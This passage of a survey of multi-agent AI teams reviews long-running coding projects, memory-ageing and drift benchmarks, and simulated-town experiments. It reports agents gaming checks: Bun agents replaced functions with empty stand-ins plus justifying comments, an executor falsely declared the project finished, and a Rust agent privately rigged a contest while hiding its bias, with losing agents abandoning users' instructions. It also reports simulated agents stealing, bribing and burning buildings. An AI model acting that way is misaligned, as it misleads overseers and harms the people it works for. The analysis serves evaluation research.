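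The terms of a truce can be a problem too. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned itself not to be seen choosing the measure to suit itself. The losers conceded, which meant abandoning their users' instructions. In other truces, the agents cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. Only the people who gave the instructions could say which language they wanted, so the best outcome would have been for the agents to ask them before damaging anything. None of Anthropic's four categories is specific to that outcome. A stricter test would record when each agent first noticed the conflict, what it damaged, and whether it asked a person before or after causing the damage.

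### Four projects that ran for hours or days

Outside controlled tests, several teams of AI agents have produced large working programs. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes an experiment at Anthropic in early 2026 in which agents built a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes how a team of agents built a web browser at Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Its sequel, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin), covers a team that rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (jarred, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from another programming language into Rust.

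| Project | Team | Time and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 agents | Two weeks, just under $20,000 | 100,000 lines; can build the Linux kernel |
| Web browser | Hundreds of agents | Close to a week | Over a million lines; far from polished |
| SQLite | Planners and workers, in four combinations of models | 73 to 85% of tests passed in four hours, 100% later; $1,339 to $10,565 | Working database engine |
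| Bun | About 64 agents | 11 days, about $165,000 | In everyday use inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool |

All four accounts come from people who built or ran the teams and work for companies that sell such tools. None includes a proper single-agent baseline, although Lin ran two models alone on the SQLite task and graded them only informally. The accounts are therefore more useful for explaining what helped or hindered a team than for deciding whether a team was needed.

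### Dividing up the work

Carlini's 16 agents had no orchestrator and could not message each other. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control system, which tracks everyone's changes, made the second choose another. The agent then did the work, merged it with the others' changes and deleted the file. A program then started a new session with an empty context, so the agent had to learn the state of the project from notes left by earlier sessions. The project used nearly 2,000 sessions.

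Cursor's first team also consisted of agents with equal status that coordinated through locks, and it failed. The agents recorded their work in a single shared file, and each had to hold a lock while changing it so that only one could do so at a time. They held the lock too long, failed to release it, or changed the file without it. Twenty agents accomplished about as much as two or three.

The difference is probably due to what each lock covered. If a team shares one lock and each agent needs it for a fraction f of its working time, at most 1/f agents can be busy at once. Output equal to that of two or three agents therefore suggests that each agent held the lock for a third to half of its time. Carlini's locks covered one task each, so claiming one didn't make the other agents wait.

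Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a change only if another agent had updated the file since it was read. This was more robust, but the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes because no agent was responsible for the whole project. Carlini's agents also tended to pick the most obvious next problem, but because there were hundreds of failing tests, that problem was usually a useful one to work on.

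In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes how Cursor arrived at a hierarchy of agents. One version had a planner, an executor responsible for carrying out the plan, workers, and a judge that decided whether to continue. This design was too rigid and had to wait for the slowest worker. The next version also had the executor plan, review, merge and do several other jobs. The executor paused at random, did workers' tasks itself and announced that the project was finished when it wasn't.

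In the final design, planners write no code. A planner divides its part of the project into tasks and can appoint subplanners for the larger ones. Workers see only their own task and finish with a handoff that covers what they did, any departures from the plan and any concerns. Lin removed an agent that had checked and combined everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. He suspects the hierarchy helps mainly by keeping code from filling up the planners' context and plans from filling up the workers'. But he hasn't tested this separately from the benefit of using more agents.

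The compiler team needed some specialists too. Agents often rewrote functions that already existed, so Carlini assigned one agent to merge the duplicates. Others worked on speed, documentation and the overall design.

### Tests as a substitute for supervision

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, since unsupervised agents will work towards whatever passes them. He collected established compiler test suites and added tests as he noticed mistakes. He also kept the output short so that it wouldn't fill the agents' context, and let them run a 1% or 10% sample instead of spending hours on the full set.

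Bun had an even better starting point, with an existing suite of over a million checks that didn't depend on the programming language. Two other agents, each with a separate context, reviewed every change and were told only to look for faults. When the translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, the team could use them as a to-do list and divide them up by component.

Agents can also satisfy a check without doing the work. When they had to make Bun's code compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments justifying them. The engineer told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the practice stopped within hours.

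The projects differed in how strictly they checked changes. Near the end of the compiler project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to block changes that broke existing code. Cursor loosened its checks while building the browser, because one small error could halt the whole team when every change had to be perfect. Many agents would rush to fix the error and get in each other's way. Lin allowed some errors and recommends keeping a separate clean version that an agent regularly repairs for release.

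Team size may explain the difference. The browser team made about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak. If 1% of changes broke something, a new fault would appear every six minutes, and a team that stopped to fix each one might never restart. At the same fault rate, a team making ten changes an hour would have one fault every ten hours, which leaves plenty of time to stop and fix it.

People stayed involved to different degrees. Lin says the week-long browser run needed no intervention once it started, although Cursor had revised the instructions between runs. The engineer on Bun monitored the work for most of the 11 days and changed the agents' procedures when something went wrong. The rewrite still introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. According to Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026), agents in the commercial version propose a plan and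 wait for human approval before they begin, because a slightly wrong assumption can ruin a job that runs for a day or more.

### Where progress stalled

The compiler team got stuck when it tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until then, agents had worked on separate failing tests or small programs. Compiling the kernel was a single task that they couldn't divide, so adding agents couldn't help. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

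Carlini used GCC, an established compiler he knew worked, to divide the task. A program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then ran, the selected files were fine. If it failed, at least one of them had exposed a bug, and further rounds with fewer files could narrow down which. This let different agents work on different files. GCC also gave the agents, who had no internet access, a reliable outside reference.

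The agents never got their compiler to fit a piece of start-up code within Linux's 32-kilobyte limit. Its version took over 60 kilobytes, so the compiler hands that step to GCC. The programs it produces also run more slowly than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to remove several such limitations, but the fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

The agents on Bun's team began undoing one another's work within two minutes of starting on the full set of files. They were working in the same folder and using version-control commands that affected everyone's unfinished changes. The engineer banned those commands and split the team across four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each.

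### Did the teams get worse as they ran?

The compiler team broke more existing features near the end, but this doesn't show that its agents had deteriorated. Every session began with an empty context, so an agent in the second week started in the same state as one on the first day. The later tasks were harder because the code had grown and each change could break more of it.

Lin reports that the browser team's error rate stayed small and constant for a week, but gives no figures. In a later run, the agents badly broke the project by restructuring all of it, then had it mostly working again within days. This is some evidence that a large team can recover from a bad state. But Lin writes that the agents still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift, and that some ran far too long.

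The SQLite experiment has the best data on change over time. Cursor compared the team design it had used earlier in the year with a new one, giving both the same task, models and time limit. It tested them on millions of database queries that the agents didn't know about. After four hours, the new design had passed 73 to 85% of the tests and the old design 11 to 77%, depending on the models. Cursor had to pause the old design's run with Grok 4.5 before the two-hour mark.

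That run had made 68,000 changes, about 70 times the new design's pace, and produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts. The new design produced fewer than 1,000 in four hours. Much of this difference comes from the old run making more changes. It had about one conflict per change, while the new design had at most about one for every two changes, if it kept making changes at its early pace. But conflicts in the old run were also accelerating, and they accumulated in files that kept growing. One file had 7,771 conflicts from 1,173 agents, while the new design's most contested file had 47. Planners unaware of one another had also built the same parts separately, including three packages for handling SQL, the database query language.

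Test scores alone can miss this kind of damage. With Fable 5 as planner and a cheaper model as worker, both designs eventually passed every test, but the old design needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. With more code, later agents have more to read and more places where their changes can conflict.

Cursor changed many things at once, so the experiment can't show which changes helped. In the new design, no two planners may settle the same question, a neutral agent resolves conflicts, and oversized files can't be changed until another agent has split them up. Several reviewers work from different information, and agents write a short guide for their successors. Cursor left GPT-5.6 Sol out of the comparison because teams running on it spiralled out of control and there was no time to adjust the instructions. The results therefore cover only models that were already fairly stable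 in this set-up.

The accelerating conflicts are the clearest sign in these projects of a team making its own work harder as it runs. They could come from the larger codebase or from the agents' accumulated context and plans. To find out, a tester could stop such a run after two hours and give its code to a new team of the same design. The codebase would be the cause if conflicts continued at the same rate, and the old agents' context and plans would be the cause if conflicts fell sharply.

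## Benchmarks of whether agents get worse with age

In a real project such as Cursor's, the work changes as the agents age. Benchmarks of ageing avoid this by asking an agent the same questions early and late in its working life. Most of the evidence so far comes from agents working alone. Two of the main studies tested single agents, one simulated teams, and one ran real teams.

### Four ways a memory can fail

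*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgingBench, which tests single agents that keep a memory from one session to the next. The underlying model normally stays the same throughout, so a decline must come from the memory or from how the model uses it. The researchers distinguish four mechanisms of decline, and the University of Texas at Austin's project website of the same name illustrates each with a scene from the benchmark's first version, released in May 2026.

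In compression, the agent drops details when it writes or rewrites its memory, before it knows which ones it will need. For example, a project's specification requires PostgreSQL and forbids any other database without a named person's written approval. After several rounds of summarising, only a vague phrase about the data platform remains, and the agent offers to set up MongoDB.

Interference occurs when a fact is still in memory but similar entries keep the agent from retrieving it. For example, a team sets a target of 85% test coverage and later reports reaching 87%. When the user asks for the target, the agent answers 87%.

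Revision failures happen when a fact changes and the agent keeps using the old version. For example, a user with a shellfish allergy learns that squid is dangerous too, but five sessions later the agent approves an order of calamari.

Maintenance failures follow a change somebody makes to the system, such as replacing the model or deleting old transcripts. For example, an agent that could name the best-selling product of 2022 can only describe it vaguely after the operator deletes the conversation history.

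These scenes overlap more than the labels suggest. By the website's own account, the squid warning disappeared when the agent summarised its memory, which is also compression. Deleting the transcripts did harm only because the summary had already lost the product's name. The revised paper separates the mechanisms better by giving each its own measure:

- Compression is the share of facts missing from memory at the end.
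- Interference is the fall in accuracy on facts that are still in memory.
- Revision is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives a version other than the current one.
- Maintenance is the number of extra facts lost when a different model takes over the memory, compared with an identical run without the change.

### How much single agents aged

Each main run of the revised benchmark lasted 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens of conversation. A simulated user stated the facts in the first eight sessions. The researchers asked about the same facts at ten points between session 8 and session 50, and a program compared the answers with a key. The table shows six of the ten memory systems, all running on GPT-6-luna. For the last column, the researchers switched the model that writes the memory to the older GPT-4o-mini at session 30.

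| Memory system | Facts missing at the end | Fall in accuracy on stored facts | Outdated answers | Extra facts lost after the model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the full record | 0% | 37 points | 54% | not applicable |
| Notebook that the agent edits | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| Summary rewritten every session | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
| Latest session in full, older ones summarised | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |
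| MemoryOS, which files conversations by topic | 0% | 22 points | 85% | 0 points |
| SimpleMem, which extracts short facts | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0 points |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts, but the right one gets harder to find as similar entries accumulate. Repeatedly rewriting a short summary reduces the clutter but loses facts that never changed. In one run, a user mentioned in session 4 that she was loyal to a skincare brand. The summary kept this fact, but every rewrite pushed it further down, from 40% of the way through the text at session 8 to 93% at session 30. The program cut anything over the summary's word limit from the end, and by session 35 the brand was gone. An agent keeping a notebook lost the same fact more abruptly, when GPT-4o-mini deleted 86 notes in one update and left five.

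Upgrading an agent's model can also make it lose stored facts. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a summarised memory from the older Haiku 4.5, the system lost 64 percentage points more of its stored facts than it would have without the upgrade. The handover itself probably didn't cause the loss, because Haiku 5.5 also lost more facts than Haiku 4.5 (88% against 30%) when each managed a summarised memory from the start.

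Two of the four measures don't measure change over time. The compression figure includes facts that the system never stored, and the revision figure is the rate of outdated answers at the end. A memory that was poor from the first session can therefore look as if it had aged. Accuracy on the same questions at different times is better evidence of degradation. With the summarised memory and Haiku 5.5, it fell from 91% at session 8 to 8% at session 50.

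This decline almost disappears in newer models when they can see the entire conversation. With the full record, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 93% to 8%, while GPT-6-luna's fell from 100% to 94% and Haiku 5.5's stayed at 97%. But even a better model can't use information that a search fails to find. With the search-based memory, Haiku 5.5's accuracy still fell from 98% to 69%.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that no memory system is best against all four mechanisms. But with Haiku 5.5, the agent's own notebook and SimpleMem come close, since none of their losses exceeds six points. The choice of model mattered a lot for these two systems because the model both writes and reads the memory.

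Even a complete record doesn't help much with facts that the agent has to work out from a history of changes. In longer runs of 200 sessions, GPT-6-luna had to track changing facts with the full record available. When a fact had gone through 30 versions, the model gave the current version 83% of the time but the correct number of versions only 6% of the time. With six versions, it gave the current version 94% of the time and the correct number 92% of the time. A counter that increases with each change would avoid the problem, and the researchers suggest storing such information in a structured form.

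The number of sessions in these tests doesn't translate directly into weeks of real work. The 50-session runs contain as much competing material as the 200-session ones, so it builds up four times as fast per session. The conversations are also synthetic, and the questions are unusually easy because they name what the user wants to know. When the researchers instead asked the agent to draft an email to "my current nutritionist", accuracy fell. Most of the failed drafts still looked complete, and only a minority of the failed replies asked the user for the missing name.

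The first version of the benchmark had more dramatic headline figures, but they came from different tests. The largest fall in recall was 85% over ten sessions, for a coding agent running on GPT-4o-mini. In another scenario, agents never broke a user's rules, even though their recall of those rules collapsed. A monitor that counted only broken rules would have missed this decline.

### Finding where the fact was lost

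A wrong answer doesn't reveal whether the agent failed to store the fact, failed to find it or misread it. AgingBench separates these by asking the same question three times under different conditions. First the agent uses its own memory as usual. Then the researchers replace its search with a perfect one, which returns every relevant item in the memory, including misleading ones. Finally they bypass the memory and give the agent the original passages from the conversation. If the accuracies are A₁, A₂ and A₃, then

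retrieval error = A₂ − A₁,
writing error = A₃ − A₂,
error in use = 1 − A₃.

Suppose an agent scores 60%, 85% and 98%. Better search would recover 25 points and better note-taking another 13. The model would lose the last 2 points even if it were given the evidence.

In one test, a user's budgeting app worked with ZephyrBank, and an acquaintance's app worked with StarlingBank. When asked which bank the user's app worked with, six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Three of the six answered correctly when given perfect search. The other three needed the original passages because their memories no longer contained a usable link between the user's app and ZephyrBank. One of these, Mem0, had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was. A developer who saw only the six identical answers might have tried to fix the search in all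 six systems, which would have helped only three.

The method underestimates errors in use because it gives the agent only clean, relevant passages. With these, GPT-6-luna failed on 2 or 3% of questions at session 50. Mixing the same passages into the agent's usual context raised the failure rate to 20% for Mem0 but left it at 2% for the search-based memory.

### More steps or more text?

A longer job involves more steps and more text to keep track of. Under Mittal's decay law, success falls roughly as pⁿ with the number of steps, n. Mittal also tried to find out, again with single agents, whether the extra steps or the extra text causes the decline.

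Agents had to keep several account balances up to date, follow a changing variable, or apply a series of edits to a short text. Mittal presented the same tasks in three ways. In the ordinary version, the agent received one instruction per turn and could see the full history. In the shortened version, it received the same instructions over the same number of turns, but saw only recent turns and a record of the current state carried forward from earlier ones. In the single-prompt version, it received all the instructions at once.

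With each doubling of the number of steps, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fell by about 36% in the ordinary version, about 33% in the single-prompt version and 50% in the shortened version. At those rates, the odds at 32 steps are 17% of the odds at 2 steps in the ordinary version and 6% in the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

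The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that cutting the history can do harm. The shortened version removed information as well as text, so an error in the carried-forward record could spoil everything after it. In the other two versions, more steps always meant more text. Showing that length is harmless would require adding text while keeping the number of steps the same, and no version did this.

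*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 studies, cites results in which web agents succeeded on 40 to 50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history. The information they needed was still in the context window, but the agents mostly lost track of the objective and repeated themselves. Mittal's tasks had at most 32 steps, so their histories may have been too short for this effect to appear. Both causes probably matter, and testers should vary them separately.

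Results on Mittal's most realistic task also raise doubts about the decay law. The agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each step to find the next one. If every step has the same chance of success, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate. Three of the stronger models had success rates far below that.

| Model | Success at 8 steps | Predicted at 16 steps | Actual at 16 steps |
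|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |

For these models, the chance of failure per step seems to rise during the task. The results are noisy, since the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 steps than at 8, but the drop for Qwen2.5-72B is too large to be chance. Extrapolating from tests at 8 steps would have been badly misleading.

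The paper's own projections are unreliable. From an average success rate of 0.61 per step, Mittal projects 42% success on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. The law gives 0.61⁸, or about 2%, for 8 steps and practically zero for 100. Averaging separate projections for each model and task could produce higher figures, because a few nearly perfect combinations would raise the average, but the paper presents its figures as following from 0.61.

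### A stability index for teams

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, turned to teams and proposed a single score for how far a team has moved from its initial behaviour. The Agent Stability Index (ASI) combines twelve measures in four groups:

ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B.

Each letter stands for the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfect stability and 0 means none.

| Group | Measures |
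|---|---|
| C: consistency of responses | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; similarity of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy |
| T: use of tools | Which tools the agents use, in what order and with what settings |
| I: coordination between agents | How often they agree; how many messages a handoff takes; how well they keep to their roles |
| B: limits on behaviour | Length of answers; new types of error; how often a person has to step in |

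The first 20 interactions are the baseline, and the index covers a moving window of 50 interactions. Rath counts a team as drifting when its score stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

Suppose a team's responses, tool use and behavioural limits all remain at 0.95, but its coordination collapses. Agreement falls to 0.30, handoff efficiency to 0.20 and role-keeping to 0.10, for an average of 0.20. The index is then

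0.30 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.7625.

The index is still above 0.75, so there is no alarm, although the agents have almost stopped working as a team. Human intervention affects the index even less. It is one of three measures in a group with a weight of 0.20, so the index would still be 0.93 if a person had to correct every interaction and all else stayed perfect. Anyone using the index should look at the twelve measures individually.

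The index can also fall when nothing is wrong. A team that finds a quicker way to work will change the order of its tool calls and perhaps the length of its answers, and both changes lower the score. Most of the measures detect drift, which may be harmless. Only a few, such as human intervention, bear directly on whether the work has got worse.

Rath uses different thresholds for drift: 0.75 for the alarm, 0.85 for the finding that drift appears after a median of 73 interactions, and 0.70 for the analysis of types of drift. A team with a score of 0.80 has therefore drifted only under the 0.85 threshold. Rath also doesn't say how far the window moves each time. If the windows don't overlap, an alarm needs 150 interactions after the baseline, and more than half of the workflows in the study were shorter than that.

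A larger problem is that Rath's results come from a simulation in which no real team took part. It covered 847 workflows in business automation, finance and compliance, and was modelled on the behaviour of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. The best-known result, a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, is a projection from this simulation that nobody has observed in deployed teams. Parts of the paper make this easy to miss, such as a list of limitations that refers to "observation windows" of up to 18 months.

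Even within the simulation, the two percentages compare workflows with an index above 0.85 to workflows with an index below 0.70, not the same teams before and after. Workflows that were difficult from the start could have ended up in the low group without deteriorating. The low group also needed about three times as much human intervention, but this is partly circular because human intervention is one of the twelve measures used to assign workflows to that group.

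The same problem affects Rath's most effective single remedy, which adds examples of a team's early behaviour to its instructions. After 200 simulated interactions, the index was 0.86 with this remedy and 0.67 without it. Such examples would probably make later behaviour more like early behaviour, which raises the index. A test on real teams would have to show that the remedy also helps them complete more tasks.

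### Role, task and state in real teams

In *Drift No More*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) ran real teams of 10 or 12 agents for up to 200 turns. Each agent had a narrow job. For example, only one agent could write to the shared memory, and another made the plans. The researchers checked whether agents pursued an old objective, stepped outside their role, or used outdated information.

All three occurred together in one conversation. At turn 47, the agent that wrote to memory began answering the user directly. The planner used a budget figure that had been replaced 12 turns earlier, and the coordinator was still directing work towards the previous objective. Each message might have looked reasonable to someone who hadn't followed the conversation.

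The researchers' remedy, ATLAS, changes the model's internal activity while it is writing. They run short descriptions of the agent's task, role and current state through the model and record which patterns of activity these produce. At each turn, ATLAS strengthens the same patterns:

h′ = (I + αK)h.

Here h is a list of numbers representing the model's internal activity, I leaves h unchanged, K picks out the patterns linked to the task, role and state, and α sets the strength of the correction. A cap limits the boost to 15% in any one direction. The task and role patterns stay fixed unless the objective changes. The state patterns fade by 5% each turn and make room for new ones, so old information loses influence.

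The table shows results for teams of 12 agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The best other method differs from row to row.

| Measure | Role prompts only | Best other method | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents keep to their roles | 73.8% | 83.8% | 93.5% |
| Agents use the latest information | 54.9% | 72.4% | 81.2% |
| Recovery of accuracy within 10 turns of a new objective | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
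| Time spent in a drifted state (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The last row deserves less weight than the others, which concern what the agents did. It appears to be based on how closely the model's internal activity matches the patterns for its task, role and state. ATLAS pushes the activity towards those patterns, so some improvement is inevitable.

ATLAS also answered more questions about long conversations correctly, 54.1% compared with 49.3% for the best other method. The internal correction accounts for only part of this lead, since the rest of the system scored 52.1% without it. Oddly, a version that put the same descriptions into the agents' prompts instead scored only 48.9%, worse than with no correction at all, and the paper doesn't explain why. The correction therefore adds about 2 to 5 points, depending on the comparison. It also requires access to the model's internal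 activity, so companies that use a closed model through its provider can't apply it.

This is the best evidence here that real teams drift as a conversation goes on. Without ATLAS, the teams' match with their task, role and current state declined over the conversation, most steeply for role. But Pramanik and colleagues didn't give the same late turns to a fresh team, which might also have struggled because those turns depended on a longer history and more changes of plan. The experiment therefore shows that the teams drifted, but not how much of the drift came from the teams themselves getting worse.

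### Separating the pair from its members

If a pair of agents does worse after a month together, either agent may have deteriorated on its own, or the two may now work together less well. A test with four combinations can separate these explanations. The scores below are invented to illustrate the method.

The tester lets agents A and B work together for a month and saves their memories. A fresh version of each has the same model, instructions and tools, but no history apart from a short, accurate briefing on the work. Without the briefing, the fresh agents would be at a disadvantage because they didn't know the project. Each pairing of an experienced or fresh A with an experienced or fresh B then gets the same new tasks.

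| | B fresh | B aged |
|---|---|---|
| **A fresh** | 90% | 85% |
| **A aged** | 84% | 65% |

The fresh pair scores 90%. Replacing fresh A with aged A lowers the score by 6 points, and replacing fresh B with aged B lowers it by 5. The aged pair would score 79% if these effects added and 79.3% if they multiplied. It scores 65%, so about 14 points of the loss come from pairing the two aged agents. A tester who compared only the fresh pair with the aged pair would see a 25-point fall and might replace one agent's memory, which would recover most of the loss without showing why.

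The 14-point gap could have two causes. A fresh partner may catch most of an aged agent's mistakes, while two aged agents let them through. Or A and B may have picked up habits or false beliefs from each other. A fifth combination, pairing aged A with an aged agent that has done B's job in a different pair, would help tell these causes apart. If this pair also scored about 65%, the likely cause would be the lack of a fresh checker, whereas a score close to 79% would make A and B's shared history the likely cause.

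Such a test needs many tasks because the uncertainty in all four scores adds up. With 100 separate tasks for each combination, the margin of error on the 14-point effect is about 15 points, so the effect could be due to chance. With 400 tasks, the margin falls to about 7.5 points. The test also needs several pairs, each run for the whole month, since one pair may have had an unusual history.

None of these studies reports such a test. Zhu and colleagues and Mittal tested agents alone, Rath simulated teams, and Pramanik and colleagues didn't mix aged and fresh members. AgingBench saves an agent's memory at every checkpoint so that a different model can use it later. Saving both agents' memories from a working pair in the same way would provide the aged agents for the test.

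## Teams placed in simulated worlds

Benchmarks that measure how agents decline over time use questions chosen in advance, so they detect only the kinds of decline their designers thought of. In a simulated world, the agents decide for themselves what to do, and testers can watch for feuds, alliances or habits that nobody planned to measure, although the causes are much harder to work out.

### Five towns with ten agents each

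*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) placed teams of ten agents in a simulated town for up to 15 days. Each agent had a fixed role, such as scientist, conflict mediator or resource strategist. The town had over 40 locations, New York's actual weather, live news and internet access. The agents had more than 120 tools, many of which worked only in certain places, so an agent had to go to the library to do research. Each agent's memory consisted of an automatic record of events, a diary and a list of its relationships with the others.

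Each agent lost energy constantly and died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. Every few days the agents presented their recent work and voted on who deserved more credits. They could also give credits away or steal them. Any agent could propose a law, a new tool, or the creation or removal of an agent, and the proposal passed with 70% support.

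Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used all four models. The crime totals below cover punches, thefts and arson, and come from Emergence AI's own account, *Emergence World*. Day 1 is the first date in the logs.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | What changed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | First suspected lies on day 10 |
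| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55 to 85% in favour | Crimes rose throughout |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of any town, about 55% in favour | Crimes levelled off after day 11 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | Few proposals, high approval | All dead within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes | All dead within seven days |

In the Grok town, an agent punched the conflict mediator within hours of the start, and the mediator hit back at once. The GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules, but they didn't do what they needed to stay alive. The Claude agents passed twelve measures on their first day, including a tax on inactivity. Proposals there needed six votes besides the author's, the average was 5.7, and nearly all of them passed with almost no objection.

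Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and say the broad outcome was the same each time. But they don't give the number of runs, and they report only one "representative" run per town. Each condition therefore has, in effect, one published result, because the ten agents in a town constantly affect one another and don't count as ten independent tests.

### Did the models change one another?

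The mixed town had three agents running on Gemini, three on Grok, and two each on Claude and GPT-5-mini. The table shows the share of each model's actions that broke the rules.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that how well an agent follows rules depends partly on how the agents around it behave. Emergence AI goes further and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. This is plausible, since models pick up one another's habits in conversation, but there is little evidence for it here.

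For Claude, it consists of three actions by one agent. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had burned down the home of a Claude agent called Kade twice, and the library twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The other Claude agent never broke a rule. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed town and 1,826 in the Claude town. If such an episode were equally likely at every action in both towns, at 1 in 4,122, the chance of seeing none in the Claude town would be

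(1 − 1/4,122)¹⁸²⁶ ≈ 0.64.

Kade's clean record in the Claude town is weak evidence that the agent behaved differently there, because nobody in that town had burned its home down. The model may have a fixed tendency to retaliate that doesn't show in a peaceful town. Only attacks on agents that had done nothing to Kade would show that it had adopted Flora's norms.

The fall in Grok's rate is much larger, and Akkil and colleagues attribute it to neighbours that mostly kept the rules. Less retaliation could also explain it. In a town of ten Grok agents, each punch tends to provoke another, while three Grok agents among calmer neighbours have fewer fights to join. That is still influence between agents, but it is a reaction to particular blows rather than a shared norm. The roles may also matter, since Grok played only three of the ten in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues argue that the model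 matters more than the role, because an agent in Kade's role broke the rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok. But the mixed town's three Gemini agents ranged from 0.6% to 7.8%, a thirteenfold gap within one model and one town that is as large as the change in Grok's rate.

The levelling-off after day 11 is also hard to interpret, because it may only reflect the loss of the most violent agents. Akkil and colleagues suggest that it could reflect restraint emerging in the population, but by Emergence AI's account, it came when seven agents died. Flora and another Gemini agent, Mira, had committed 91% of the violations that the paper traces to individual agents. Mira then cast the deciding vote for its own removal and also voted to remove its partner, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*.

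The records are also inconsistent, so the rates in the table are rough at best. The paper traces 237 violations in the mixed town to individual agents, while the company counts 352 crimes there. Flora set 28 fires according to one part of the paper and 56 according to another.

### How the rules invited crime

The tools for punching, stealing and arson carried warnings that these acts were illegal, and Akkil and colleagues say they included them to create moral dilemmas. But the instructions also gave agents reasons to commit crimes. They listed punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, just before stating that violence is a crime. A theft could bring in up to ten credits, more than three times what an agent started with. The conflict mediator's role called for "physical confrontations". The description of the arson tool reserved it for a character "driven to destruction,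 revenge, or chaos", which reads like a stage direction, so an agent that burned down the library may have been acting out a role.

All five towns had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why the Claude town had no crimes and the Gemini town had 683. The models evidently handled the mixed signals differently. That is useful to know, but we can't use it to estimate how often the same agents would do harm in a job that doesn't reward harm.

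The results are also of little use for judging the companies' best models. Akkil and colleagues chose inexpensive models because of the long running time, and the Grok version was one that doesn't reason before answering. The models weren't quite evenly matched either, since GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash are small, while Sonnet is in the middle of Anthropic's range. Akkil and colleagues warn against using the results to rank models, but Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, called Claude the safest in its headline.

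Emergence AI sells agents and orchestration systems to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Verdict that no guardrails within a model will keep such systems predictable, and called for formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system can't break certain rules. None of the five towns tested such a safeguard. Removing the arson tool would have been a much simpler one. The paper makes the more modest argument that software which blocks an action is more dependable than an instruction not to take it. That fits the results from the coding teams in which new members did better when software enforced the rules than when they only read them.

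### Survival is not coordination

Emergence AI describes the town as a whole as having no goal, so there was no common task on which to judge how well the agents divided the work or combined their results. Survival depended largely on each agent looking after its own energy, and a group can keep crime low by doing very little. A group could also do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Every Gemini agent survived amid hundreds of crimes, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed two and all died.

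Other parts of the logs come closer to measuring coordination, and they suggest there was little of it. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to trade favours for votes and five offers of bribes. Across all the towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes. In one of the two trades, the recipient ended up returning the payment. Agents could also write tools for everyone to use, but only two went into service, and agents used them nine times in total. The Claude town added one tool and 32 constitutional articles.

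In the mixed town, the survivors approved a new member called Lux, wrote a welcome protocol and published a letter to the newcomer, but Lux never appeared. The week would still have looked productive if measured by the number of laws, votes or messages.

### A world with adjustable difficulty

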